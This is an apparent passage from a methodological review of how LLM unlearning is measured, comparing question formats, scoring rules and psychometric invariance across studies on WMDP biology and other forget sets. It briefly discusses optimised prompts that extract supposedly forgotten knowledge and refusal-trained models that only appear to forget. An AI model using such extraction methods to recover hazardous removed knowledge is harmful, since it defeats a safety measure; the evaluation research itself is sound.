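| RMU | direct only | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| RMU | SUITE | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| NPO | direct only | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| NPO | SUITE | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | direct only | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Gradient difference | SUITE | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After direct-only training, the RMU model revealed 1 of the 25 facts under direct questioning and 20 once indirect questions were added. Unfamiliar answer tokens cannot explain the difference, because the answer, 73 seconds, is the same in both formats. Peleg and colleagues found a likelier cause when they asked the model unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger". RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the word was capitalized, even in a question about its spelling, but had no effect when it was in lower case. RMU seems to have tied the disruption to the name and left the facts about the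 accident in place.

NPO's forgetting carried over fairly well to indirect questions but badly to reverse ones. This fits the problem with answer tokens, since training on direct questions alone made "73" less likely but never lowered the probability of "Challenger". The 92% figure for reverse questions is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because every reverse question on the topic has essentially the same answer. A model could get most of them right by knowing only that a shuttle called Challenger was lost.

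The scoring is also strict. Each question has 15 variants (ten paraphrases and five sentences with a blank), and a fact counts as known if any variant reveals it. This is sensible for safety, where one leak may be enough to cause harm, but it gives lucky guesses more influence on the score. If a model without the fact had a 5% chance of guessing it on each variant, and the guesses were independent, it would be scored as knowing the fact 54% of the time. For a number like 73, the chance per variant is probably much lower than 5%. A comparable model never trained on the facts would have shown how often guessing succeeds, but the facts are so well known that no such model exists.

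Wider training closed most of the gaps for NPO and gradient difference, including on indirect questions absent from the training data, but RMU hardly improved. Wider training also reduced the damage from gradient difference, whose average score on retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% for the base model. NPO's score stayed at about 40%. Part of the dependence on question form in earlier studies may therefore come from narrow training data, which a developer could fix without a new technique.

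JensUn++, the technique that Peleg and colleagues propose, gets the best results in SUITE. After the Llama model had unlearned all four topics in turn, it revealed 3% of the facts across all three question types, down from 95%. Adversarial prompts that it had not seen in training did not raise this figure. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, even when part of the correct answer is already written out. The results therefore show that the suppression holds across many kinds of question, but leave open whether the facts are gone.

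### Questions that need several facts

A question can also test a forgotten fact indirectly, by asking for something that follows from it. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a man called Louis Joseph, whose French citizenship a model is supposed to forget. They ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, but answering it takes two steps, from the man to France and from France to Europe.

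This is a chain question, one of six logical structures in their benchmark. An elimination question requires the model to rule out the alternatives, and a modus tollens question requires it to reason backwards from a false consequence. Qian and colleagues tested six techniques on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, forget quality, is one minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. A value of 100% means the model gets nothing right, and a negative value means its accuracy has improved. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two techniques not yet described: a task vector, which subtracts the weight changes that fine-tuning on the material would cause, and attention shifting, which makes the model attend less to key words in the forget set.

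| Technique | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

No question structure is hardest for every technique. The task vector looks effective on chain questions, at 63.5%, but much less so on modus tollens, at 27.6%. Elimination questions recover the most forgotten knowledge from models treated with gradient ascent, but among the least from those treated with RMU or attention shifting. A tester who chose one indirect format in advance could therefore make almost any of these techniques look better or worse than the others.

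Chain questions, the usual kind of multi-hop test, are not generally harder to block than direct ones. Across the 18 combinations of model and technique, forget quality is lower on chain questions in ten and higher in eight. In 17 of the 18, at least one of the six structures scores below the direct question, but this is weak evidence that structure matters. If the seven scores differed only by chance, the same thing would happen in about 15 of 18 cases, because the direct question would be the lowest only one time in seven. Large gaps, such as the one between 72% and 27%, are much better evidence.

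Even a large gap can have other causes. Someone who has forgotten Louis Joseph's nationality may still guess from his name that he came from Europe. Conversely, a model that reasons less well will fail multi-hop questions even if it remembers the facts. On the Wikidata questions, a technique called PALU reached 93.0% forget quality with Llama but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. Separating lost knowledge from lost reasoning would require retain questions for each structure.

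The negative values are hard to interpret as a measure of memory. With attention shifting, accuracy on another structure, applying a general rule to a case, rose by 54.8%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the base model must have answered fewer than 65% of those questions correctly. Unlearning presumably changed how the model approached the questions, and that change could also be affecting the positive scores.

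### Second tries and earlier conversation

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, kept the multiple-choice format but gave the model another attempt after a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B to unlearn biology and tested both on the WMDP questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, they told it so and asked again. In one version, they also barred it from repeating the same letter.

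Chance accuracy is higher in that version. A model guessing at random gets 25% right on the first try. It then chooses among three options on the remaining 75% and gets a third of those right, which brings its total to 50%. Totals of about 70% for gradient ascent and NPO are therefore less striking than they seem next to a first-round score of 25%. Accuracy on the second try alone is a fairer measure, with chance at 33.3%. These are the Llama results, with MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, for comparison.

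| Model | Biology, first try | Biology, second try | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 60.3 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 55.2 |

The base model scores lower on its second try than on its first because only the questions it found hard are left. The gradient ascent model scores higher on its second try. Its 67.5% is 51% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 56% for the base model's first try. The gradient ascent model therefore seems to retain nearly all of its biology knowledge.

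The MMLU scores suggest why the first try failed. Gradient ascent and NPO also reduced general knowledge to near chance, so little of the apparent forgetting in these models was specific to biology. Three of the unlearned models also have exactly the same first-round accuracy, 24.90%, as they would if they all answered every question with the same letter. Barring that letter would force them to use what they knew. The previous section described this kind of disturbed multiple-choice answering, and a second try is an easy way to detect it. Telling a model it was wrong gives it some information, but asking it to reconsider without saying whether it was right also raised accuracy, to 41.5% for gradient ascent and 47.8% for NPO.

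RMU, by contrast, got only 5% of the way from chance to a perfect score on its second try, and its MMLU score hardly fell. Pan and Wang suspect rigidity more than erasure, since the model changed its answer only 18% of the time after being told it was wrong. Another of their experiments supports this. When they gave the RMU model an MMLU question after a conversation about biology questions from WMDP, its accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 23.0%, while a conversation about sociology raised it to about 61%. Biology text anywhere in the conversation apparently disrupts the model's later answers. That fits the behaviour of RMU in SUITE, and it would explain why second tries fail to bring the knowledge out, because the biological terms are still in the conversation. Rewording the questions without those terms would be a better test. Pan and Wang also used only multiple-choice questions.

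They also report that earlier conversation revives forgotten biology in the other models, even when the conversation is about another subject. For Llama with NPO and an added penalty for drifting from the base model, a series of multiple-choice questions on sociology raised biology accuracy from 25.8% to 33.4% and MMLU accuracy from 28.4% to 36.9%. The gain was 7.6 points on biology and 8.5 on general knowledge, so it was not specific to biology. The conversation probably helped a damaged model answer multiple-choice questions again.

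### Text derived from the forget set

*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested sentences instead of questions. They argue that if a developer removes a novel from a model, the model should also get worse at text that draws on the novel. They generated sentences that became more probable when a model was fine-tuned on the forget set, and kept only those whose internal representations were far from those of the original sentences. They compared seven measures of unlearning on the original and derived sentences, for three models, three forget sets and two unlearning techniques (NPO and RMU).

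In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores on the two kinds of text differed by more than half a standard deviation. The derived text appeared less forgotten in 68 of those 77 and more forgotten in the other nine. Differences this large appeared in 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, but in only 22 of 42 for the biology texts. The sample was deliberately difficult. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance requirement, the differences shrank, and some nearly vanished.

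Their motivating example, which used real fan fiction, is flawed because they had fine-tuned the model on the fan fiction as well as on the novels, and then unlearned only one novel. Their measure estimates whether a model has seen a text in training, so it may have been correct when it indicated that the fan fiction had not been unlearned. The generated sentences avoid this problem, but they still test a looser idea of forgetting than ORT does. Training on a novel can make a sentence more probable because of the sentence's style or vocabulary, even if it contains no fact from the book.

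### The same variants on a retrained model

Most of these experiments treat a correct answer to a reworded question as a sign that the knowledge survived. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests that assumption on image-and-text models by comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. This retraining was possible because the material came from fine-tuning. The question variants reorder the answer options. With the LLaVA model on one benchmark, unlearned models answered 13% of the forget questions incorrectly in the original order but correctly in every variant, compared with 26% for the retrained model. On a second benchmark, the figures were 23% for the unlearned models and 17% for the retrained model. Across the five settings with results, neither kind of model had a consistently higher rate.

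Without the retrained model for comparison, a tester might have taken the 13% for hidden knowledge. Most of what the original LLaVA model had gained from fine-tuning was also tied to the exact questions. Its accuracy on the forget questions was 18 points above the retrained model's with the options in their original order, but only 5 to 7 points above it when they were rotated. Reordering options is a much milder change than leaving out a name or adding a step of reasoning, and facts that appear thousands of times in ordinary training data are probably less tied to one wording. The result therefore does not overturn the findings from SUITE or ORT, where some gaps are far larger than 13%, but smaller recoveries need to be compared with a retrained model before they count as evidence of retained knowledge.

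## How much does the verdict depend on how answers are scored?

Two testers can ask the same model the same questions and report different amounts of forgetting because they score its output differently. The scoring rule is part of the format, so it can add its own method variance.

### One question under six scoring rules

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model "In which city was Stephen King born?" with the options A. Boston; B. Portland, Maine; C. Chicago; and D. Denver. The correct answer is B. In the table, q is the question, a is the text of one option, and P is the probability the model assigns. The figures are invented.

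| Scoring rule | What the tester computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | the largest of P(A), P(B), P(C) and P(D), given q and the list | Boston (0.30 against 0.15 for B) |
| Letter against all tokens | the most probable next token of any kind, given q and the list | no letter ("I", with 0.40) |
| Summed text | the largest log P(a given q) | Boston (−2.0 against −2.4) |
| Length-corrected text | the largest log P(a given q) ÷ number of tokens in a | Portland, Maine (−0.8 against −2.0) |
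| Text relative to a baseline | the largest log P(a given q) − log P(a without q) | Portland, Maine (7.0 against 4.0) |
| Free generation | the answer the model writes, compared with the key | refusal ("I don't know") |

"Portland, Maine" has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −1.9, −0.4 and −0.1. Summing them favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes that penalty but can overcorrect, because "Maine" is easy to predict after "Portland" whoever the question is about. The baseline rule, also called PMI scoring, subtracts the log-probability the answer would have without the question.

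All three text rules here are forms of cloze scoring, since the model never sees the list of options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options therefore cannot matter. Order can matter for lettered questions, so the study runs those in both the original and reversed order.

Papers do not always calculate "WMDP accuracy" the same way. Li and colleagues used the most probable letter, whereas *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a formula that sums the log-probabilities of each candidate answer without correcting for length. If the candidates are full texts, this formula favours short answers, but the longest option on WMDP is correct far more often than chance. A model that lacks the knowledge could therefore score below 25%, which a reader might mistake for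 unusually thorough forgetting.

### Letters and free answers under an optimised prompt

Feng and colleagues compared scoring rules using an optimised prompt, which is text that a computer search has selected because it makes a model more likely to give the answers it was meant to lose. With this prompt, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% by most probable letter but only 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote. (Whether such a prompt supplies some of the answers itself is a matter for a later section.)

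The gap of 27.6 points partly reflects guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four letters on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so 53.9% corresponds to knowing about 39%. A model that writes answers without seeing any options can hardly guess, so 26.3% corresponds to knowing about 26%, which narrows the gap to about 12 points. But if the prompt still listed the options when the model wrote its answers, guessing could again reach 25%, and 26.3% would show almost no knowledge.

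Some questions also stop making sense without their options. One example in Feng and colleagues' paper is about which animal model "the study" used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, without identifying the study. A knowledgeable language model might pick correctly from pigs, goats, rats and mice, but a wrong answer given without those options is little evidence of what the model has lost.

In another experiment, they took the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject and compared Zephyr-7B with versions of it that had undergone RMU or NPO. They measured how often a short optimised text could bring out the correct answer in three tasks:

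- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, both techniques lowered the success rate slightly.
- When the correct letter had to beat every token in the model's vocabulary, both lowered it a lot.
- When the model had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate and NPO raised it above that of the base model.

The first two tasks use the same questions and letters, so the much larger fall in the second probably means that the unlearned models had become less likely to begin their answers with a letter, which is different from losing knowledge of biology.

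NPO's result on the third task also depends on how the results are summarized. Feng and colleagues also divided the length of each answer by the length of the shortest added text that produced it, so a higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. The median ratio for biology was 2.50 in the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO made biology answers harder to extract, even though the success rate rose. Both can be true if the NPO model produces more answers but typically needs longer added text. With 100 questions, each success rate also has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

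### The cross-format leakage matrix

Because of results like these, Feng and colleagues recommend that developers publish a cross-format leakage matrix, a table of how much forget-set information a model reveals in each format. A simple version has a row for each task and a column for each model, base and unlearned. They argue that a model has not truly unlearned something if it can still produce it in another format, so the verdict depends on the cell with the most leakage.

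This matrix contains success rates, whereas Campbell and Fiske's contains correlations. A tester can fill it in for a single model, and it still works when every score is near zero. But it provides only convergent evidence unless it also covers topics the model was supposed to keep. Chemistry was such a topic in the experiment above, because none of the models had unlearned it. The NPO models still did worse than the base model on chemistry in both letter tasks, while RMU stayed close to the base model. Part of NPO's drop on biology was therefore probably not specific to biology.

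Each cell also needs its own floor, because a model that knows nothing could score 30% when it picks a letter and 5% when it writes a free answer.

### Multiple-choice shortcuts and the floor for each rule

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models nearly provide such floors. The researchers tested them on two subsets of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions.

The robust set is the 868-question test mentioned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues built it by showing three models only the answer options and removing the 405 questions that all three got right. The models had chosen correctly 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. By these figures, they would still get about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, so some clues are left.

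The 405 removed questions also tested knowledge of biology, though. One asks what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses, and only the correct option describes the enzyme's function, so someone who knew the biology could answer without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter lowered accuracy from 73.33% to 49.14% on the removed questions, but only from 43.20% to 34.68% on the robust set. If the removed questions had tested only test-taking tricks, leaving biology out of the training data should have made little difference to them. The robust set is less open to shortcuts, but accuracy on it starts lower, so forgetting can reduce it less.

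For the cloze set, O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that can't be answered without seeing the list of options, such as those with the option "Both A and C". They scored the other 1,076 by the length-corrected probability of each answer's text. These are the results in percent, from runs whose scores differ from the figures above by less than a percentage point. The weaker filter used a classifier to restore some documents that the keyword search had flagged.

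| Model | Robust set, by letter | Cloze set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 |
| Stronger filter | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Weaker filter | 33.99 | 26.77 |

With a floor of 25%, the stronger filter removed only 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the robust set but all of it on the cloze set, even though the same documents were missing from the training data in both cases. This is probably because a model of this size can reach about 35% on the robust set by using general biology to rule out options. It is also possible that the filter missed some relevant documents and that the cloze test is too insensitive to show what the model learned from them. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test.

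O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents, and accuracy on the robust set rose by about 2 points for both.

Circuit breaking gives slightly lower scores than filtering on the robust set and slightly higher scores on the cloze set. A developer who scored only letter answers would therefore prefer circuit breaking. But if a model that simply lacks the knowledge would score about 35%, a model that scores lower has not forgotten more. Its ability to choose between biology options has probably suffered too, since circuit breaking is designed to scramble how the model processes such text. The higher cloze scores after circuit breaking suggest that some of the knowledge still affects the model's output.

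### Refusals and "I don't know" options

Refusals and wrong answers both score zero against an answer key, so *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately for nine techniques on the WMDP biology questions. One of them, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse but also rewards normal answers to other questions. The model then refused many questions when answering freely, but still did well on the multiple-choice version. Someone who saw only the free answers could have reported that the capability had been removed.

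They also asked each refused question a second time. When they added two rounds of IDK+AP training to an RMU model, it refused 63.41% of the questions the first time but only 26.17% both times, so it repeated about 41% of its refusals. Their own technique, ReVa, trains the model's hidden states towards those that accompany a refusal, and with it the model repeated about 75%. If a model refuses a question and then answers it correctly, it still has the knowledge, but a repeated refusal doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. With RMU alone, the model refused just 1.36% of questions, and Gu and colleagues found that such models tend to invent answers instead.

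Another approach is to add "I don't know" as a fifth option. In *Leak@k* (2025), the original model chose this option on 12.4% of the WMDP biology questions, an RMU model on 62.5% and an NPO model on 94.2%. *Leak@k* cites this, along with the NPO model's masked and garbled answers, as evidence that NPO effectively removes the knowledge.

A control experiment by Gu and colleagues casts doubt on that interpretation. They replaced the text of the fifth option, "I don't know", with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose this sentence about as often as they had chosen "I don't know". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The model had been choosing the fifth option because it avoided the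 first four letters, not because it was admitting ignorance.

A preference for the letter E cannot fully explain the 94.2%, because *Leak@k* ranked the options by the probability of their text. But NPO makes technical biology text less probable, so almost any ordinary sentence might score higher than four technical options. Scoring an irrelevant sentence the same way would test this. RMU models chose "I don't know" 62.5% of the time in the study that scored text, but only 8.79% of the time in the one that scored letters. The studies may also differ in their models and wording, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

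Results can also depend on how refusals are identified. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared two methods on leading models of early 2026, which had not undergone unlearning. It mainly used another language model to judge the answers. Searching for typical refusal phrases instead would have made four of its five exploratory findings spurious, reversed or overstated. Model judges are not fully reliable either. When a second model rescored 200 responses, its agreement with the original scores on the refusal tests was only 0.49 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On questions about social bias, it was 0.93.

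### Selecting an answer and writing one

Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with free-form written answers for twelve unlearning techniques, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the WMDP questions. They scored the written answers by entailment, which measures whether an answer is factually consistent with the original model's. RMU and NPO could produce the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different entailment scores. In one example, both models picked a wrong option, which would normally count as forgetting, but wrote nonsense when asked to answer in words.

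The entailment score separates techniques that look identical when scored by answer letter, but nonsense, a refusal and a confident false answer can all score low. The score also compares each answer with the original model's answer, which Fan and colleagues treat as correct. Where the original model was wrong, an unlearned model that repeats the mistake is scored as remembering, and one that gives the right answer appears to have forgotten.

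Tests of retained ability suggest that some of NPO's apparent forgetting is general damage. NPO and RMU scored similarly on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but NPO did much worse when the model had to produce text to follow instructions or solve school mathematics problems. *RA²* (2026) found that gradient ascent and gradient difference produced degenerate text even on general-knowledge questions. It reports the share of empty, extremely short or highly repetitive answers separately, so readers can see how many low scores come from broken text.

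Techniques that train refusals score poorly on Fan and colleagues' multiple-choice tests because the models still choose many correct letters. Some of these techniques score much better when the models answer freely. Fan and colleagues call it short-sighted to judge them by multiple choice alone, which is fair if the developer wants a model that doesn't give dangerous answers. But multiple-choice accuracy is more informative about whether the capability was removed, provided that accuracy is clearly above the floor. Fan and colleagues also average the two forgetting scores, which can make a technique that blocks free answers but leaves multiple-choice knowledge intact look moderately successful at both.

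### Separating the format from the scorer

Comparisons between multiple choice and free answers usually change the scorer along with the format. Gringras gave five models 220 matched items in both formats. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model marked the free answers. On the 50 MMLU questions, accuracy was 85.4% in multiple choice and 76.2% in free answers, and all five models did better in multiple choice. Gringras states that such gaps reflect the whole procedure and can't be attributed to format alone.

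Guessing may explain about half of the 9.2-point gap, since a score of 85.4% with four options corresponds to knowing about 81% of the answers and guessing the rest. Wording also explains some of it, because three questions referred to options that the free version no longer showed. Without them, the gap in the models' direct answers fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The rest of the gap could arise because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, or because the judge was strict. No single correction would work for every topic. On items testing whether models simply agree with a user's opinion, free-answer scores were 19.6 points higher than multiple-choice scores, and the top-scoring model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6.

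To separate the two effects, a tester can change one thing at a time:

1. Show the options, let the model write its answer, and extract the chosen letter with a program.
2. Have a judge mark those same written answers.
3. Hide the options, let the model write a new answer, and use the same judge.
4. Keep the options hidden and apply cloze scoring.

Any difference between steps 1 and 2 comes from the scorer, because the answers are identical. The difference between steps 2 and 3 comes from showing or hiding the options, as long as the judge is equally accurate on both sets of answers. Step 4 shows what changes when the model's probabilities for four fixed answers replace the text it writes.

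The judge's own errors need measuring as well. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy is s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives

p = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a model that gets nothing right still scores 5%, so the floor for judged free answers is f. A tester can estimate both rates by having people mark a sample of answers. The sample should include plenty from the unlearned model, whose output may contain more nonsense and refusals than the base model's. Gringras's check with a second judge used responses from a different part of his study, so he does not use it to correct the gaps between formats.

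Researchers can also test a scorer before any unlearning, by comparing the marks it gives to a model trained on the forget set and a model never trained on it. If the marks are similar, the scorer cannot detect forgetting, whatever the unlearned model scores. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that a lenient rule for accepting answers and a score based on shared words hid most of the evidence that models had memorised the forget set.

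## When can scores from two formats or languages be compared?

Scores from two formats might not be comparable even if every scorer were accurate. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's multiple-choice score by 40 points and its free-answer score by 20. The same loss of knowledge could cause both drops if multiple-choice scores respond more strongly to knowledge, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean twice as much forgetting. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare test results between countries or between translations of a questionnaire. They use the term "measurement invariance" for the condition that makes such comparisons fair.

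### Measurement invariance and its levels

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh. Let x be a score, w the ability that the test is meant to measure, and v the group that the test-taker belongs to. A test is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of the three, where F gives the probability of scoring x or lower. In words, once someone knows a test-taker's ability, the group tells them nothing more about the likely score. The groups can still differ in ability. If models score lower in Swahili because they can recall less in Swahili, the test may be invariant. If models with equal ability score lower in Swahili, it isn't.

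In tests of unlearning, v can be the language, the format, or whether a model has undergone unlearning. Meredith points out that a test that is invariant between the sexes may no longer be invariant once the researcher also divides people by age. Similarly, two formats comparable in ordinary models may not be comparable in models that have been through unlearning.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers usually check invariance with a simple model of scores. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain it as a regression:

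score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading is the points gained per unit of ability. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which ability | Only whether the tests have the same structure |
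| Metric | Also the loadings | Rises and falls in scores |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Individual scores, including a pass or fail |

Most comparisons of forgetting need metric invariance, which means that loadings are equal across formats or languages. If a model loses 2 units of ability, its score falls 40 points in a format with a loading of 20 but only 20 points in a format with a loading of 10. Intercepts can differ, because they cancel when the tester subtracts the later score from the earlier one within each format.

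Strict invariance matters when a developer sets a threshold. Suppose a model counts as safe if it scores below 30%, and its expected score is 35% in each of two formats. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 points in one format and 8 in the other, the model has about a 5% chance of passing in the first and 27% in the second. Meredith argued for similar reasons that fair comparison requires strict invariance. Many researchers test only weaker forms of invariance. Wu and colleagues, who agree with Meredith, cite a review of applied psychology in which 99% of invariance studies tested the loadings but only 12% tested the intercepts.

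As with small tests of forgetting, finding no difference is only weak evidence of invariance. But Wu and colleagues warn that the usual test flags trivial differences in very large samples.

### Item response models

A straight line fits percentages badly, because no score can go above 100% or below zero. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead, and gives each question (or item) its own curve. Let θ be a model's ability, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The probability of a correct answer has three common versions:

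- One parameter: σ(θ − b), where b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
- Two parameters: σ(a(θ − b)), where a is the discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- Three parameters: c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the chance that a model with very low ability still answers correctly. With four options, c is often near 0.25.

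Difficulty is much like an intercept, and discrimination is much like a loading. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, where one logit is a difference of one in the natural logarithm of the odds. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this scale has no natural zero. An ability of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the difficulty of the questions.

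Most tests of unlearning need more than one ability estimate per model. According to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), in the one- and two-parameter versions of item response theory, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each question correctly. A model that has lost virology but kept history does not fit that pattern, so a tester would need to estimate a separate ability for each topic.

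### Equal losses can produce unequal falls

Suppose unlearning reduces a language model's ability on the forget topic from 2 to 0, and the tester measures it in two formats that follow the one-parameter model. In the format with difficulty 0, the score drops 38 points, from 88% to 50%. In the format with difficulty −2, the same loss of ability lowers the score by only 10 points, from 98% to 88%.

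The unequal falls alone are not evidence that the easier format uncovered knowledge that unlearning had merely hidden in the harder one, and no such difference between the formats exists here. The 88% may still show that the model knows a lot, if a never-trained model would score far lower.

Converting the scores to log-odds solves the problem in this example, because ln(p/(1 − p)) falls by 2 in both formats. Expressing each fall as a share of the possible fall does not solve it, because with a floor of zero the shares are 43% and 10%. The log-odds conversion depends on the one-parameter model being right, and it becomes unstable when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct answers raises the log-odds by 0.7.

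Other differences between formats also affect how far scores fall. If the harder format also allowed guessing among four options, the same loss of ability would lower the score from about 91% to 62.5%, a fall of 29 points instead of 38. With no guessing but a discrimination of 0.5, the fall would be 23 points. Such differences could partly explain why scores on spelled-out answers and direct questions fell by different amounts in the ORT benchmark.

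Memory researchers have long known about this problem. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* cautions that the share of items people recall is very unlikely to be linearly related to the underlying memory. Transforming the scores can therefore create or remove a difference between two drops in score. Scores at the floor can also hide a difference. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, nine of the 20 people who had practised the material only twice scored zero after a week, so faster forgetting in that group might have gone unnoticed.

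A tester can avoid choosing a formula by comparing the unlearned model with ordinary models that learned different amounts of the topic and never went through unlearning. Suppose ordinary models that score 50% in the harder format typically score 88% in the easier one. If the unlearned model also scores 50% and 88%, an equal loss in both formats explains both drops. If it scores 50% and 98% instead, it doesn't fit the ordinary pattern, which is evidence that the unlearning technique affected one format more than the other.

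### Differential item functioning and anchor items

Two versions of a test can be comparable on average even if some of their questions are not. A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents this by adding a term γ to the two-parameter curve for one of the groups. At equal ability, that group's odds of a correct answer are then e^γ times the other group's. If γ is 1 and the other group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the group with the added term has a 73% chance.

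Such shifts are hard to separate from a real difference in ability. Suppose a group of models takes a five-question test in English and Swahili. In Swahili, four questions look 1 logit harder and the fifth looks 3 logits harder. One explanation is that the models' ability is 1 logit lower in Swahili and the fifth question is 2 logits harder than it should be. Another is that their ability is 3 logits lower and the other four questions are each 2 logits easier than they should be. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, and collecting more answers to the same five questions, however many, would not show which is correct.

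Researchers usually deal with this by choosing anchor items, questions they assume work the same way in both groups. They use the anchors to estimate the difference in ability, then measure how far the other questions have shifted. Unless they have outside reasons for trusting the anchors, this is circular, because they need to know the difference in ability to tell which questions haven't shifted, and they need those questions to estimate the difference.

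Chen and colleagues choose the explanation with the smallest total shift, which in the example is the one with a single shifted question, because its total is 2 logits against 8. In the one-parameter case, this is sure to work if more than half the questions are unaffected. That condition is plausible for a school exam that experts have checked, but Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that nobody can confirm from real data that the anchors were well chosen. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, still call choosing anchors a significant challenge.

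The assumption that most questions are unaffected fits unlearning particularly badly. Training a model to refuse everything about viruses makes every virology question harder to answer by a similar amount. The analysis would find no shifted questions and report the whole change as a loss of ability.

### How much do questions shift in translation?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this on about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages from the MGSM benchmark and 400 questions in seven languages from a translated version of MMLU. They fitted the item response models separately in each language and compared the results.

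Difficulty was the most stable property. Its rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 on both tests, compared with 0.35 for the guessing parameter and 0.10 for discrimination. Random error cannot explain most of the disagreement about discrimination, because the estimates correlated at about 0.6 when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and analysed the same language with each half.

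This result matters for comparing drops in score, because discrimination determines how far a score drops when ability does. However, the correlations are about individual questions, and do not show whether total scores in two languages respond differently to a loss of knowledge. One question may discriminate more in German and another in Thai, and over 250 questions these differences could largely cancel out.

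To find questions whose difficulty shifted between languages, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. On average across languages, 48.3% of the remaining questions on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU had shifted significantly relative to English. The mean size of the shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. They estimate that these shifts change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a typical question and about 38 points for questions with significant shifts.

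The choice of anchors affects these percentages. Dhar and colleagues picked the anchors from the same data they then tested, which guaranteed that the remaining questions were the less stable ones. If all the anchors were unaffected, the percentages among all questions, counting the anchors, would be about 36% on MGSM and 24% on MMLU. If some anchors had also shifted, the estimates for the other questions could be too high or too low.

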